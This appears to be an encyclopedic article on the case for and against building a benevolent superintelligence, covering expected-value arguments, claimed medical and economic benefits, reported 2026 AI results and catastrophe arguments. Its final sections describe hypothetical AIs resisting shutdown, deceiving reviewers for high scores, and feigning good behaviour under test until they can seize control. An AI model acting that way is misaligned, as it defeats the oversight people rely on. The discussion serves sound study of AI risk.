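# Should humanity build a benevolent superintelligence? How people weigh the benefits against the danger

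## What is being weighed?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Friendly AI will still be our master*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), uses the same definition. People have argued for more than fifty years about what would happen if someone built one. Some expect it to end disease, poverty and war, while others expect it to kill everyone, or to leave people alive in a world they no longer run. The benefits and dangers of trying to build a benevolent one could therefore both be very large. People disagree about how large each is, and some deny that comparing them is the right way to decide whether to build it.

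Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, a lower bar than superintelligence. How much lower depends on how strictly one reads "matches" and "most". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that when the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said AGI already exists and 5.9% said superintelligence does.

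The distance between the two might be short. If people can build an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, that AI may be able to build one slightly more intelligent again, and so on. Writers call this an intelligence explosion. Sparrow notes that the process might finish before anyone could interrupt it, because most of the improvement would happen in software.

A few more terms recur in the debate. An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing its own actions in the world, rather than only answering questions. Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. A benevolent superintelligence (called "friendly" in older writing) cares about human welfare and acts on that care. An AI can be aligned with its makers without being benevolent, for example if it does exactly what a cruel owner wants. An existential risk is a risk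 of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects even if people survive.

### Power, knowledge and goodness

A superintelligence would have great but limited power and knowledge, and these would not make it good. More intelligence makes a system better at reaching its goals, whatever those goals are. Writers sometimes describe a superintelligence as God-like, which can mislead because traditional theology holds that God has unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and perfect goodness, and that these are inseparable.

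Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that is built to make paperclips and uses human beings as raw material. The AI bears people no ill will and works very well, but its goal leaves out nearly everything its makers cared about, including their reasons for wanting paperclips. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to recognize what is right and do it. That claim is disputed, and anyone who relied on it to build a superintelligence would be risking everyone's survival on its being true.

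*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine report and one of the earliest popular articles on the subject, makes the same point. It reported on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could push a ramp up to a platform, roll up it and shove a block off the top. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, told Darrach that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would reach genius level a few months later. Colleagues thought his timetable optimistic and suggested fifteen years. By Darrach's account, all of them agreed that such a machine would come and that it could wipe out war and poverty.

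Minsky said there was no guarantee that the machines would act in our interests unless people provided one, which would not be easy. A computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that overrode its ethical instructions, even without malice. Once computers had control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." He also thought little of pulling the plug as a remedy. Switching off a system that runs a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and a rival power with its own machines would gain the advantage.

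Minsky's date was wrong by decades, which is a reason to be cautious about new predictions. His remark about pets does not depend on the date. It describes a good outcome, or at least a lucky one, in which the machines keep us and perhaps treat us well. Sparrow builds on it to argue that people in that position would not be free.

Bostrom opens his 2014 book with *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, a story about the problem of order. Some sparrows, worn out from building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them. It could build, look after the old and the young, give advice and watch for the neighbourhood cat. An elder named Pastus proposes sending out scouts for an abandoned owlet or an egg. Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed and bad-tempered bird, objects, asking whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. Pastus replies that taming sounds very difficult and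 finding an egg will be difficult enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off, but two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They soon discover that Pastus was right about how hard it is, especially with no owl to practise on. The story ends with them still working, afraid that the others will come back with an egg before they have an answer.

Readers usually side with Scronkfinkle, and Bostrom plainly invites them to. But the remaining sparrows' difficulty lends Pastus some support. If nobody can learn to tame owls without an owl, then "solve it first" may be advice that no one can follow, and raising a very small owl under close guard may be the better course. The birds also never ask what life under a tame owl would be like, or whether the sparrows in the next garden should have a say.

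### The case for building and two cases against

People who favour building superintelligence argue that without it, everyone now alive will grow old and die, many of them poor or ill. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) assumes that superintelligence arrives, without arguing for building it, and describes what could follow. Cheap machines could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Economic growth might speed up by several orders of magnitude, medicine might advance as quickly, and ageing might soon stop limiting human lifespan. If this picture is even roughly right, people will also die because of delay, and anyone who refuses to build must justify that decision to those who would have lived. Supporters can accept that the danger is serious, as long as they think careful work can reduce it to a level that the benefits justify.

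Opponents who fear catastrophe answer that good intentions are irrelevant because nobody knows how to carry them out. The makers would have to give the machine the right goals before it became too capable to correct, since a system smarter than its makers could foresee and defeat their attempts to restrain it. They would also have to do this in a hurry. Bostrom and colleagues describe how developers racing to be first would spend less on safety research and accept fewer delays to install and test controls. People ordinarily learn to handle dangerous technology by surviving their mistakes, which they could not do if a mistake caused extinction. The benefits, they argue, would still be available in fifty years, once somebody understood how to build the machine safely.

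Another objection applies even if the superintelligence is benevolent. Suppose a ruler governs well, and no one can ever resist, remove or overrule them. The subjects may have everything they want, but only because the ruler allows it. On this view, being free means that nobody has that kind of power over you, and a superintelligence would have it over everyone, however gently it behaved.

### Expected value and p(doom)

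People often compare a possible benefit with a danger by calculating an expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The probability that gets the most attention in this debate is p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Suppose that a good outcome would be worth G to someone, that a catastrophe would cost L, and that not building counts as zero. If p is the probability of catastrophe once somebody builds, and every other outcome is good, the expected value of building is

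(1 − p) × G − p × L,

which is above zero whenever p is less than G / (G + L).

In an imaginary example, Anna and Ben both put p at 10%. Anna counts only her own life. She has 40 years left and thinks a benevolent superintelligence would give her 60 more. Building it is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = +50 years to her, and she would come out ahead at any p below 60%. Ben is the same age and expects the same benefit for himself, but he also counts what later generations would lose through extinction, and sets the loss at 1,000 years. His sum is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −46 years, so he should refuse at any p above about 5.7%. They agree about the machine's safety and what it could do for them, and reach opposite answers only because Ben includes later generations.

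People could also disagree about the baseline, meaning what would happen without superintelligence. Someone who expects nuclear war or an engineered pandemic to end civilisation anyway is comparing the gamble with something worse than ordinary life continuing. People may also differ on timing. Bostrom and colleagues observe that those who care a great deal about their own long-term survival have reason to want superintelligence soon enough to save them. Those who give little weight to years far in the future might prefer to delay it until they are close to death, since its arrival could bring a period of extra danger.

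Quoted values of p(doom) need care for another reason. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it was that, before 2050, advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give a number.

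Even though the question was unusually precise, an answer to it combines the probability that somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI by 2050 and the probability that catastrophe follows if they do. One respondent might say 10% because she thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by then and a 50% chance of ending in disaster if it does. Another might say 10% because he is sure it will arrive and thinks it has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. Only the second probability belongs in Anna's and Ben's sums, and the two respondents disagree widely about it.

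### Four disputes

The calculation helps separate questions that people often argue about all at once. G is the size of the benefits, and the evidence for it comes from medicine, economics and the limits of what intelligence alone can achieve. The size of the danger depends on p and L. Estimating these requires evidence from computer science and from how present systems behave, as well as a view about how much of the future to count.

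Measuring a machine's reliability cannot show whether benevolence would be enough, that is, whether the outcome the formula counts as a success really is one. The issue drew attention in the industry late in 2026, when commentators began to argue about "handoverism", the idea of handing the future over to AI. In *AI #197*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people said they opposed it, but that many also recognised that the known alternatives look even worse once a superintelligence exists. He concludes that without a good plan for an aligned superintelligence, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one.

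Who may decide is a separate question from whether the benefits outweigh the danger. Even if building a superintelligence had positive expected value for every person on Earth, a handful of companies or governments would still be risking the lives of billions of people, some of whom would refuse if asked. Neither a larger estimate of the benefits nor proof that the machine was benevolent would remove that objection.

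### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both new in November, are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the index (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance with research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Humans still direct the research. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

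Forecasts range over more than two decades. In June the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction), assuming it arrives before 2100. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their much earlier dates had barely changed. By November METR's report had led them to change those dates considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No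 Time*, puts the chance that an AI able to replace those researchers arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower feat than reaching the institute's AGI, which must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasters' recent record favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

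## What good could a benevolent superintelligence do?

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is one of the fullest accounts of what very powerful AI could do for people. Its author, Dario Amodei, has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such AI, and he admits that AI companies praising AI can come across as propagandists. He imagines the five to ten years after the arrival of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can carry out tasks that last for weeks. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which may be somewhat less than a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The essay is useful mainly because it also explains where more intelligence would not help.

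Amodei lists five things that would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful, much as a shortage of planes limits an air force with plenty of pilots. First, processes in the outside world take time, so cells need days to grow however clever the researcher is. Second, the data may not exist, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Third, some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Fourth, laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an aligned AI would not simply override them. Fifth, nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects a very capable AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, though not at first, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

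### Medicine and longer life

Amodei argues that AI could make medical progress much faster by speeding up a small number of major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one of these a year, usually a tool for measuring or changing living things, and that they arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system now used to edit genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. If a shortage of talented researchers is holding them back, millions of AIs doing research might make them ten times as fast. Medicine would then make 50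 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

Many biologists have doubted that AI can do this, because clever analysis cannot make up for poor data. Amodei answers that his imagined AI would do a biologist's whole job. It would design experiments, direct people or robots to run them, and invent better instruments, so it could collect the data it lacked. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and mice to age, so he limits his estimate to a tenfold speed-up and doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

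The tenfold figure is a guess, and CRISPR is weaker evidence for it than it first seems. The 25-year delay looks like wasted time because we now know which bacterial oddity was useful. At the time it was one of very many, and researchers would have had to test a lot of useless ones in the laboratory to find it.

Clinical trials are another likely obstacle. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it helps. When a treatment plainly works, researchers can find out sooner and regulators move faster, as when they approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. This is a good answer for diseases that kill within weeks or months, but a weaker one for ageing, where the result that matters takes decades to appear. Amodei accepts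 this, and says researchers would need reliable biological markers of ageing to tell early whether a treatment was working. He adds in a note that we might double the human lifespan within his ten years without yet knowing it.

His boldest prediction is that the human lifespan will double, to about 150 years. He also expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. He supports the lifespan prediction by pointing out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century. But as he acknowledges, that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, and slowing ageing is a different problem. Drugs that already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% are better evidence. They show that a mammal's maximum lifespan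 can be extended, but they don't show that anyone is close to a drug that works in people.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects still greater benefits. He imagines therapies that return old and sick people to youthful health, such as by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease has destroyed. About 170,000 people now die every day. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 years on average, and his calculations of acceptable risk depend heavily on that figure.

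### Wealth

A cure helps only the people who can get it. Amodei puts yearly output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI made the rich world richer and did little for the rest. He is less confident about spreading the benefits than about medical progress, because inventions don't remove corruption, weak institutions or distrust of new treatments. He is still fairly hopeful about health, since central campaigns wiped out smallpox and a vaccine that people need only once is much easier to deliver than a treatment they need every time they fall ill. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

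In his "dream scenario" for incomes, poor countries grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI advice and half from new technology spreading by itself. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 grows to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, before allowing for population growth, and only the ten-year figure is near China's level.

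Amodei offers East Asia as a precedent, where several countries grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century after their governments made a few good decisions. One was to build industries that exported to richer countries, which worked partly because wages were low. If machines can soon make the same goods for less anywhere, countries that have not yet industrialised may be unable to follow that route. Amodei notes that automation is a difficulty for such countries and leaves it to economists and policymakers.

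Rich countries have a similar problem. He thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that most people can no longer earn a living by working. Total wealth would be enormous, but people would depend on some new arrangement for their share. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer, and says that nobody has yet described the rest well.

### Peace and protection

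Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to make humanity safer as well as richer. It could tell governments the likely results of their decisions, help them coordinate to avoid war, and counter new biological weapons. A trusted and accurate adviser might prevent wars that begin because each side misjudges the other.

Amodei is very hopeful about using AI against disease, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour peace or democracy. In a conflict, unlike in medicine, both sides can use AI. It could also give dictators much better propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that join them. The peace would then depend on the power the coalition gained through AI.

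*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, extends this doubt to poverty and climate change. These problems persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their own short-term interests. A solution would have to work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone, and there may be no such solution for even a superintelligence to find. This argument applies no matter when a superintelligence is built. The chapter also questions whether anyone can build one soon, but much of its evidence comes from AI systems that newer ones have surpassed.

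But invention can sometimes make coordination easier. Governments argue about emissions because cutting them is expensive. If AI research made clean energy the cheapest kind, as Amodei hopes, much of that argument would disappear. Invention would not settle a dispute over territory or religion, where the parties want incompatible things.

Protection against other existential risks is a stronger part of Bostrom's case. He expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow, and an engineered pandemic is the clearest example. Researchers can already adapt mRNA vaccines quickly to a new target, and a superintelligence might design one within days of the first cases. But attackers with a comparable AI could use the same biology to design the next pathogen. The protection is therefore most reliable if the benevolent superintelligence is well ahead of every rival. That lead would also give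 it, or whoever directs it, power over everyone else.

### What would make it benevolent?

A "benevolent" superintelligence could be one that obeys instructions, satisfies the preferences people have now, does what they would want if they knew more and thought better, or does what is morally right. The choice of definition hardly matters for curing malaria, because almost everyone wants a cure. But when people want something terrible, what the superintelligence would do depends on the definition.

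In a hypothetical country of ten million people, nine million want to expel the other million, a religious minority. Many in the majority believe a false rumour that the minority poisoned a city's water. The elected government asks a superintelligence to plan the expulsion.

A superintelligence that obeys instructions would plan an expulsion competently if told to. Obedience has a real advantage, because people who realize they made a mistake can give a new instruction. But the results can be no better than the people giving the instructions.

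If the machine satisfies present preferences, it has to consider the minority's wishes too, and the answer depends on how it adds up everyone's wishes. If it simply counts heads, the majority wins nine to one. It might instead weigh how much each person cares. Suppose the expulsion would give each member of the majority 1 unit of satisfaction and take 20 from each member of the minority. The total is a loss of 11 million units, so the machine refuses. If each member of the minority would lose only 5, the total is a gain of 4 million and the machine goes ahead. Few people would accept that a minority's safety should depend on how strongly its neighbours dislike it.

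Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, give another reason not to build our present values into a machine. If the ancient Greeks had done so, they would have locked in the values of people who kept slaves. We presumably have moral blind spots too, and we should leave room to discover them. They describe one proposal to have the machine work out what our values would be if we knew more, were wiser and were more like the people we wish we were.

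The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better ("extrapolated"), and act only where these wishes largely agree ("coherent"). In the imaginary country, it would work out what the nine million would want if they knew the rumour was false and had lived alongside the people they want to expel. Many of them would probably drop the demand. Some might not, but the minority would presumably still object, so their wishes would conflict and the machine would have no grounds for helping with the expulsion. It might have no grounds for preventing it either. Nobody could easily check its answer, because the majority would have only the machine's word for what better-informed versions of themselves would want.

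A superintelligence that does what is morally right would refuse to help a government persecute a minority, whatever anyone wanted, because persecution is wrong. It might even protect the minority against the government. This works only if moral questions have right answers and the machine cares about finding them. Intelligence alone may not make it care, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that it is easy to find clever people who are immoral. A machine that did care might conclude something almost no human would accept, such as that we should give up our resources to beings capable of greater happiness.

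The minority would probably be safest under a machine that pursued extrapolated volition or moral rightness, but either kind could overrule what living people say they want. A machine built for obedience or present preferences would leave people in charge even when they were badly wrong. Amodei does not choose between these four goals, though he leans towards restraint. He expects an aligned AI to respect laws, and he thinks it would be wrong to force new treatments on people who refuse them. If he is right, some benefits will arrive late or never reach some people, because a benevolent machine will respect laws and refusals.

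### What AI had delivered by late 2026

Current AI already gives some evidence about the speed-up in research, and the most striking results are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. The company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), so on most of them the model either failed or produced nothing that OpenAI thought worth publishing.

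One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports the manuscript's claim that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved, puts the boundary at 1/2. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a human who proved the 7/8 result would win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, no questions asked.

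Some of the results may be wrong. About 42% of the main results have proofs translated into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after publishing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen more.

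Lean also cannot show that a result is new or worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts related to his field. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found in the collection a solution to one of his favourite problems but could not understand it.

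An earlier result has firmer support. In September OpenAI announced that its agents, with around 10,000 running at a time, had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations for moving fluids always stay smooth. The agents had found a vortex that grows thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, so the answer was no. The proof-checking software Lean confirmed the proof, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denies.

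The originality of the work is harder to judge. OpenAI says that a single prompt to a single agent produced nearly every manuscript in the October collection. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the results. In another of the company's proofs, the key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributes this to superhuman patience in combining known ideas, without any profound leap. That kind of patience might be enough for medicine. According to Amodei, biologists were slow to use CRISPR because nobody connected facts that were already available.

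Anthropic has tried almost exactly that experiment. In September 2026 it reported that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent found that some viruses that infect bacteria have short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Amodei said it might turn out to be a new way of editing genes.

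Nobody yet knows what the system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes a geneticist, Aaron Engelhart, who called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. The work had not been peer reviewed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had studied the same system for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those findings. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier published work describing the system, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence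 that Anthropic had used Mestre's work. Because his team says it had already studied the system for four years, the discovery may not have been the first even if it was independent.

These results support the first half of Amodei's argument better than the second. AI has moved very fast in mathematics, where his limits hardly apply because the work needs no cells, patients or permits, though people now have to read hundreds of manuscripts at human speed. In biology the search took less than a day, but scientists still have to find out in the laboratory whether the system is useful. AI can evidently produce promising leads very quickly, but nobody has yet shown that it can turn them into treatments nearly as quickly. None of this work tests whether a superintelligence would be benevolent. It also came from systems well short of superintelligence, which is one reason to ask whether people could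 have many of the benefits without building one.

### Would life still have a purpose?

More than two dozen Fields Medalists signed an open letter in 2026 warning that AI companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Mathematicians want answers, but they also value working towards them, which teaches them new techniques and leads them to new questions. Their complaint is a narrower version of an old objection to benevolent superintelligence, that people might have nothing to live for if machines did everything important better than they could.

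Amodei replies that hardly anyone is the best in the world at anything now, and most people do not seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games, and it does not bother him that others are much better at them. People could still spend years on a difficult project, and he thinks most of the meaning in their lives comes from other people.

Bostrom takes the objection further in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). People who lost paid work would still have their hobbies, their studies and their children. But if technology solved every practical problem, those activities might lose their point as well. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brain. Bostrom answers that a great deal would survive. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial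 goals, as players do when they accept rules that forbid the easiest way to win. And some purposes would depend on other people's wishes, as when a friend wants you to sing at her wedding even though a machine could sing better.

These replies are convincing about leisure and friendship, but less so about the wish to be needed. A game in which nobody can die would not replace surgery for a surgeon who values saving lives, and some people would feel that loss badly. But it would be very strange to keep patients ill so that surgeons could go on curing them.

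## Why might building one be unwise even if its makers mean well?

A superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent wars only if it pursued those goals, and opponents who fear catastrophe doubt that well-meaning engineers can make sure it does. Their argument has four premises:

1. When a far more capable agent has goals that conflict with ours, it gets its way.
2. The makers of an AI shape its goals only indirectly, through training.
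3. Nobody can fully test the AI beforehand in the situation that matters, which is when it is able to take control.
4. A mistake in that situation may be irreversible.

These premises leave open whether a superintelligence would have bad goals, but they show that if it did, its makers might not find out until it was too late to do anything about it.

### Gorillas and a second species

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the danger behind the first premise as the "gorilla problem". Gorillas and humans descend from the same ancestors, but humans became more intelligent, and gorillas now survive only where people leave them enough forest. Hardly anyone wants to harm gorillas, but people clear the forest for timber, farmland and metals. Russell worries that machines more intelligent than us would put us in the gorillas' position.

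The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, makes a similar comparison, which he calls the "second species" argument. Humans control the world because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at those tasks and don't want to obey, humanity will be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. This would happen only if people built AIs much smarter than themselves, the AIs were agents with large-scale goals, those goals conflicted with ours, and the AIs gained control as a result. Ngo is most confident that people will build AIs much smarter than themselves and least confident that these AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. He concedes that his reasoning may rely too much on treating AIs like people.

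The comparison with other species is only suggestive. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People will also choose how to build and train AIs, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. The research group AI Impacts objects that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but has no power over people. It adds that humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them store and share what they learn.

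These objections weaken the comparison but don't remove the danger. A calculator has no goals, so we can learn little from it about an agent that has them. Culture might help AIs at least as much as it helps us, because they already learn from what people have written, and copies of one AI could share discoveries more easily than people can.

An AI with a harmless goal could still come into conflict with us. Suppose someone tells a very capable AI to reduce pollution. It could do more with more money, more computers and more influence over factories, and it could do nothing if somebody switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to gain power and prevent a shutdown, as would an AI with almost any other goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI seeking power would work out what people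 were doing to stop it and plan around them.

The incentive to seek power is weaker for some goals than for others. Carlsmith points out that an AI that cared only about the next five minutes would be less dangerous, because power usually takes longer to acquire and use. It would also be less useful. People want AI to run companies and carry out long research projects, so they have a strong reason to build the more dangerous kind.

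### What training teaches

Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes AI as "grown rather than designed". A training process repeatedly adjusts the system so that its behaviour scores better; engineers do not write its goals into it. But the score depends on behaviour people can observe, and different goals can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a company trains an AI to run drug trials, and reviewers score its reports. An AI whose goal is to help patients recover will write accurate reports. So will an AI whose only goal is high scores, as long as the reviewers catch every false report. Training therefore rewards the two equally. They behave differently only once they can write false reports that no reviewer can catch. If a drug then fails, the first AI will report the failure, while the second will report a success.

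In this example, the score stands in for what the company really wants. Carlsmith says such a stand-in can stop working when an AI tries hard enough to maximise it. A very capable AI could get top scores by deceiving the reviewers, changing what they like, or, in an extreme case, forcing a reviewer's hand onto the button.

He adds that even a perfect score would not guarantee the right goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. It produced people who want sex, food and status, because wanting those things used to lead to descendants. Then people invented contraception, and understanding what evolution selected them for does not make them want more children. Similarly, an AI might understand exactly what its makers wanted and still want something else.

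Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that an AI's goals would be as bad as this suggests. In her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she argues that an AI might get human values only slightly wrong, and that such an error might do little harm, since people's values already differ. AI systems also learned to draw realistic faces without anyone listing every feature a face needs, so perhaps they can learn values without leaving out something vital. She also questions whether capable AIs would pursue any goal single-mindedly enough to seek control of the whole world.

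The face example shows that AI can learn what people recognise as a face. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a system can know what people value without caring about it, as some psychopaths do. But Grace is right that nobody knows how close an AI's goals would have to be to ours for things to go well. Present AI systems pick up much ordinary human decency from their training, and a mostly decent AI might do no worse than many human rulers have.

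Grace also observes that similar reasoning would seem to imply that corporations are dangerous, since they can do far more than any individual and often pursue goals that differ from human welfare. Yet corporations have not taken over the world, which shows that capability and imperfect goals are not enough to cause disaster. Corporations, however, consist of people who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police. A company run entirely by AIs might have no such people.

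### The test nobody can run

Engineers would find it hard to test whether an AI has the wrong goals. An AI that planned to take control as soon as it could would have a reason to behave well while it was too weak to succeed, so its good behaviour would not distinguish it from an AI that would never take control. The only conclusive test would be to give it a real opportunity, and if it seized control, it might be impossible to stop. Engineers can stage a fake opportunity, but a superintelligence might realise that it was fake.

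This kind of deception is not inevitable. Carlsmith notes that the AI would have to care about what happened after the test, expect to benefit from being released, and escape detection by people looking for this behaviour. But a deceptive AI might also stay hidden after release, working honestly for years until other events had weakened people's ability to respond.

The argument depends most on the claim that a superintelligence's first serious failure could come when engineers can no longer correct it. If they could test the system in realistic conditions and fix its mistakes, bad goals would be a damaging but ordinary problem.

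The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, disputes that claim. He accepts that people could do little against a superintelligence that decided to exterminate them, but he doesn't expect AI research to produce one. He argues that AIs will learn to act in the world gradually, so the first ones with bad goals will pursue them clumsily. Suppose an AI built to study cancer decides to give people cancer. It will probably start by recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and somebody will notice. Engineers can then correct it much as parents correct a child, but unlike parents, they can also reprogram it.

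Agar considers controlling AI the same kind of problem as building a better car battery. Nobody has made the battery yet, but engineers know roughly where the solution will come from. He contrasts this with fetching a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past, which nobody has any idea how to do. He thinks delaying AI research would also delay a solution to the control problem.

Parts of Agar's argument are out of date. He expected programmers to find and rewrite the "offending lines of code", but a modern AI's goals are not written in particular lines. Engineers must retrain it, and punishing visible misbehaviour may teach it either to behave or to avoid getting caught. Progress also may not be gradual, since an intelligence explosion could leave people too little time to learn from each failure.

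Still, gradual progress would help a lot. Carlsmith also thinks people may see and contain increasingly severe failures, such as AIs stealing money or seizing infrastructure. These could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. But he worries that even after such warnings, competition would keep companies using AIs they did not know how to make safe.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

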